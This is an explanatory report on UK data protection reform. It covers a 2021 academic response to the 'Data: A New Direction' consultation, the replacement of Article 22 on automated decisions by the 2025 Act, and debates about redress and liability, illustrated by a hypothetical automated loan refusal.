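McAuley's other joint response of 2021 was about data protection and was not Hub work. On 10 September the government opened a consultation, "Data: A New Direction", on loosening the data protection rules that the UK had inherited from the European Union. McAuley and six other academics replied on 19 November, the day it closed. Their *Response to the Government's 'Data: A New Direction' Consultation* (Chen, Dove and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges a research council grant and does not mention the Hub. The University of Edinburgh's *Next Generation Digital Economy Centre* lists the same grant number under "Trusted Data Driven Products", a £4 million programme at Horizon, and Horizon Digital Economy Research names McAuley as one of its two directors.

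Its other authors were Lilian Edwards, Ansgar Koene, Anna-Maria Piskopani and Lachlan Urquhart. Edwards is a professor of law, and Chen, Dove and Urquhart had all published on data protection, but nothing shows who drafted which answers. They answered only the questions on research, organisations' accountability and cookies. The questions on automated decisions were in a different part of the consultation, so McAuley took no position in this document on whether people should keep the right to have a human review a computer's decision.

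### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online to borrow £5,000 and the lender's software turns her down within seconds. Her credit file shows an unpaid debt that belongs to the previous tenant of her flat, but she doesn't know this.

In 2021, Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, gave people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 exempted decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The lender would probably have relied on the contract exception, although "necessary" was debatable, since a lender can employ people to read applications. It would then have had to let the woman put her case, contest the refusal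 and ask for a human to step in. She was also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, which might have led her to the false debt.

A government taskforce had recommended removing Article 22, and the consultation asked whether people agreed. Open Rights Group's *Removing the right to human review* quotes the question, which proposed that any of the ordinary lawful grounds for using personal data would be enough for a fully automated decision, provided that the organisation followed the rest of data protection law. One of those grounds is "legitimate interests", which could well include avoiding bad debts. The woman could still have asked for her data and had the false debt corrected. But nobody at the lender would have had to review the refusal, and her right to learn about the logic behind it might also have gone, because that right was worded by reference to Article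 22.

The government had reasonable arguments for letting software make the first decision, but they don't show that a person who asks for a review should be denied one. Ministers told the UK Parliament of "persistent uncertainty" about how to apply the rules to new technology. The consultation partly confirmed this, as many respondents did not know how much human involvement it took for a decision to stop being "solely" automated. A cautious lender might have given up useful software, or paid someone to confirm every refusal without considering it. For a small loan, having a person assess every application could also cost more than the lender would earn in interest, but reviews cost much less when only some applicants ask for them.

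The UK government dropped the idea of removing Article 22. *Data: a new direction* (2022), its reply to the consultation, records 2,924 responses and says that the "vast majority" of those who answered the question about removal opposed it. The government pointed out that people who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public. It still wanted to change Article 22 from a general prohibition into a right to specific safeguards.

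### The duties that McAuley and his co-authors defended

Chen and colleagues focused mostly on what organisations must do before anyone complains. The government wanted to replace several fixed duties with a "privacy management programme", which each organisation would design around its own risks. Chen and colleagues strongly opposed ending the requirements to assess the impact of risky data use, appoint a data protection officer and keep records of processing.

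All of these could have helped the woman who was refused a loan. In an impact assessment, the lender should have considered what would happen if the software matched an applicant to someone else's debt, before switching it on. The records would have shown what kinds of data the lender held and how long it meant to keep them. She could have complained to a named data protection officer, and Chen and colleagues argued that naming someone makes it less likely that everyone in an organisation leaves the problem to somebody else. A small lender would not have had to hire anyone, because the law allows organisations to outsource the job.

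They compared impact assessments to health and safety checks, and said they had seen people without legal training use the regulator's templates "with great success". They also pointed out that during the pandemic a published assessment was often the only way for outsiders to scrutinise a contact-tracing app or vaccine passport.

Their evidence on cost was thinner. They said several times that they knew of no evidence that the duties were a serious burden, which is weaker than having evidence that they were not. Their own research among makers of internet-connected devices had found companies complaining that the rules were "one-size-fits-all", which supports the government's case, and that they lacked baseline requirements, which supports the authors' case. They concluded that small firms would find clear, specific rules easier to follow than a programme they had to design themselves. That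 is probably right for a small lender, but less so for a firm whose use of data is nearly harmless.

They also defended "prior consultation", the duty to ask the regulator before using data in a way whose high risk the organisation cannot reduce, although few organisations had ever asked. They suggested that the duty might be working as a deterrent, leading organisations to abandon or fix risky plans before reaching that stage, but accepted that some might simply be ignoring the law. The number of consultations does not show which explanation is right, and they wanted the government to enforce the duty either way.

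Their argument about Europe has held up better. Companies that sell in the EU have to meet its standards whatever the UK does, so lighter British rules would save them little. With weaker rules, the UK might also lose its "adequacy" status, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU. Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that worries about adequacy eventually stopped the government from making the sweeping reforms it had wanted. Many other respondents had also raised EU data flows, so the outcome cannot be credited to this response. Impact assessments were still in use in 2026, when the government asked organisations how they approached them.

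Chen and colleagues opposed a new legal ground for using personal data in research, partly because companies could use it without the ethics committees that universities have. The government decided against the new ground, though its reason was that researchers seemed comfortable with the existing ones. But it went ahead with another change that Chen and colleagues had strongly opposed, which lets researchers reuse data for a new study without informing the people concerned if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

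They wanted the rules on cookies to depend on risk. Websites could set strictly necessary cookies freely and use analytics cookies unless the visitor opted out, but would need prior consent for tracking cookies. Cookies designed for unfair discrimination would be illegal even with consent. Their tick-box answers were sometimes harsher than their explanations. For example, they "strongly" disagreed with ending the consent requirement for analytics cookies, but then accepted that an opt-out could replace prior consent.

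McAuley had come closer to automated decisions a year earlier in another Horizon document, *Response to the consultation on The National Data Strategy*, in which McAuley, Edwards and Chen (2020) warned that algorithms could unfairly disadvantage poorer people in areas such as employment, benefits and fraud detection. They cited that summer's controversy over school exam grades, in which critics said an algorithm had treated some groups of students unfairly. Equality law does not protect people from discrimination for being poor as such, so software that marked down applicants from poor postcodes might be lawful and still do the harm they described. They asked for an independent body to oversee data use in public projects, for records of the data and models used, and for organisations to publish their impact assessments by default. They also wanted any attempt to "water down GDPR protection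 after Brexit" to be "repelled". Their examples did not include credit, although McAuley had mentioned automated credit scoring in his launch statement for the Hub.

### The law since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The lender no longer has to show that an automated decision is necessary for the contract, but it must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions made before 5 February 2026 still fall under the old Article 22.

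For the woman in the example, the new safeguards are close to what she had before, and much better than what she would have had if Article 22 had been removed. She has also been able to use a new statutory procedure for data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

Tighter limits apply to sensitive data. If the lender's software reads her bank statements and counts payments to a clinic or a trade union against her, the decision is based partly on her health or union membership. The lender would then need either her explicit consent to use the personal data behind the decision or to meet a much narrower test that includes substantial public interest.

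These safeguards apply only if the decision had "no meaningful human involvement", the phrase that now defines "solely" automated. An employee who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the applicants have none of the new rights. The Act requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling (here, using personal data to predict how someone will behave), but it sets no minimum for the human's time, knowledge or power to disagree. Ministers can settle particular cases through regulations, which Parliament must approve.

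The UK government seems unsure how this works in practice. In July 2026 it published a call for evidence under the title *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*, which asked how organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" and what happens to people who contest automated decisions. It said legal uncertainty might discourage companies from adopting AI, and that effective protections were essential for public trust. The call closed on 9 September.

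### Reasons for decisions, and weak redress

Some of McAuley's colleagues in the TAS programme had by then asked for more than the Act provides. *AI regulation* (Krook, Downer and colleagues, 2023) was the Hub's response to a government white paper that proposed a "pro-innovation" approach. Its fourteen listed authors include Ramchurn but not McAuley, so it is evidence only of his colleagues' position.

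They argued that when an automated decision directly affects someone's life or livelihood, the organisation should give reasons, including the variables the algorithm took into account, rather than just say that AI made it. A letter saying "our automated system has declined your application" gives the applicant nothing to dispute. If it said "you were declined because of an unpaid debt recorded at your address in 2019", she could reply that she moved in two years later. The Act requires "information about decisions" but does not say that this must include reasons, though ministers could add that requirement by regulations.

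Krook and colleagues also called data protection rights a weak means of redress because they rely on individuals to bring challenges. People without money or legal help may not do so, and job applicants may not know that software has assessed them. Krook and colleagues' main example was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly sent welfare recipients debt notices worth A$1.2 billion and ended in a settlement that cost the government A$1.8 billion. The software spread people's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits while unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year.

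Individual appeals are a poor remedy for an error like that. If the lender's software makes the same address mistake with 2,000 applicants and 40 contest it, the lender may correct those 40 refusals and leave the other 1,960 in place. Krook and colleagues therefore wanted continuous monitoring, independent checks and a simple central system for reporting problems, modelled on the Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines. These measures would catch more errors, but somebody has to do the monitoring, and regulators had told the Hub at a workshop in May 2023 that they were short of technical experts.

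Krook and colleagues' criticism of a system that leaves enforcement to the people harmed is largely compatible with the 2021 response, which defended the duties that data protection law places on organisations and mainly wanted the government to enforce that law. One such duty, the impact assessment, protects all 2,000 applicants, including those who never complain. Both groups also feared that companies would treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise. They differ more over whether existing law is enough, and the 2021 response does not discuss legal liability for AI.

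### Who is responsible

When asked, Krook and colleagues said that existing law would not allocate responsibility for AI fairly and effectively. They thought the boundary between a system's developers and its users was unclear, and harder to draw when several companies had adapted the same model.

Suppose one company built the lender's software, the lender adjusted it, and a credit reference agency supplied the false debt record. The woman would know to ask the lender for a review, because the 2025 Act requires the lender to provide one. If she borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, she could seek compensation under data protection law, but that would be harder because she would have to work out who had broken it. The lender could blame the agency's data, and the agency could say that the software should have checked the name as well as the address.

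The authors wanted responsibility settled before anyone adopts a system, and suggested building in ways to trace who did what, much as a data recorder might for a car. For high-risk systems, they also proposed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without anyone having to prove it was at fault, compulsory insurance, and special compensation funds, with the oil pollution fund as one model.

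These would suit a robot that injures someone better than they suit a refused loan. An oil spill does visible damage, but a refused applicant may have lost very little, or might have been refused by a careful human too, and a fund would have to decide which before paying. The government's worry about burdening new companies is also partly justified here, since a small software firm cannot foresee everything a lender will do with its model. Krook and colleagues replied that a "light touch" would let companies interpret the rules in whatever way made them look best. The question of how organisations that share data and AI systems divide responsibility between them came up again in the 2026 call for evidence.
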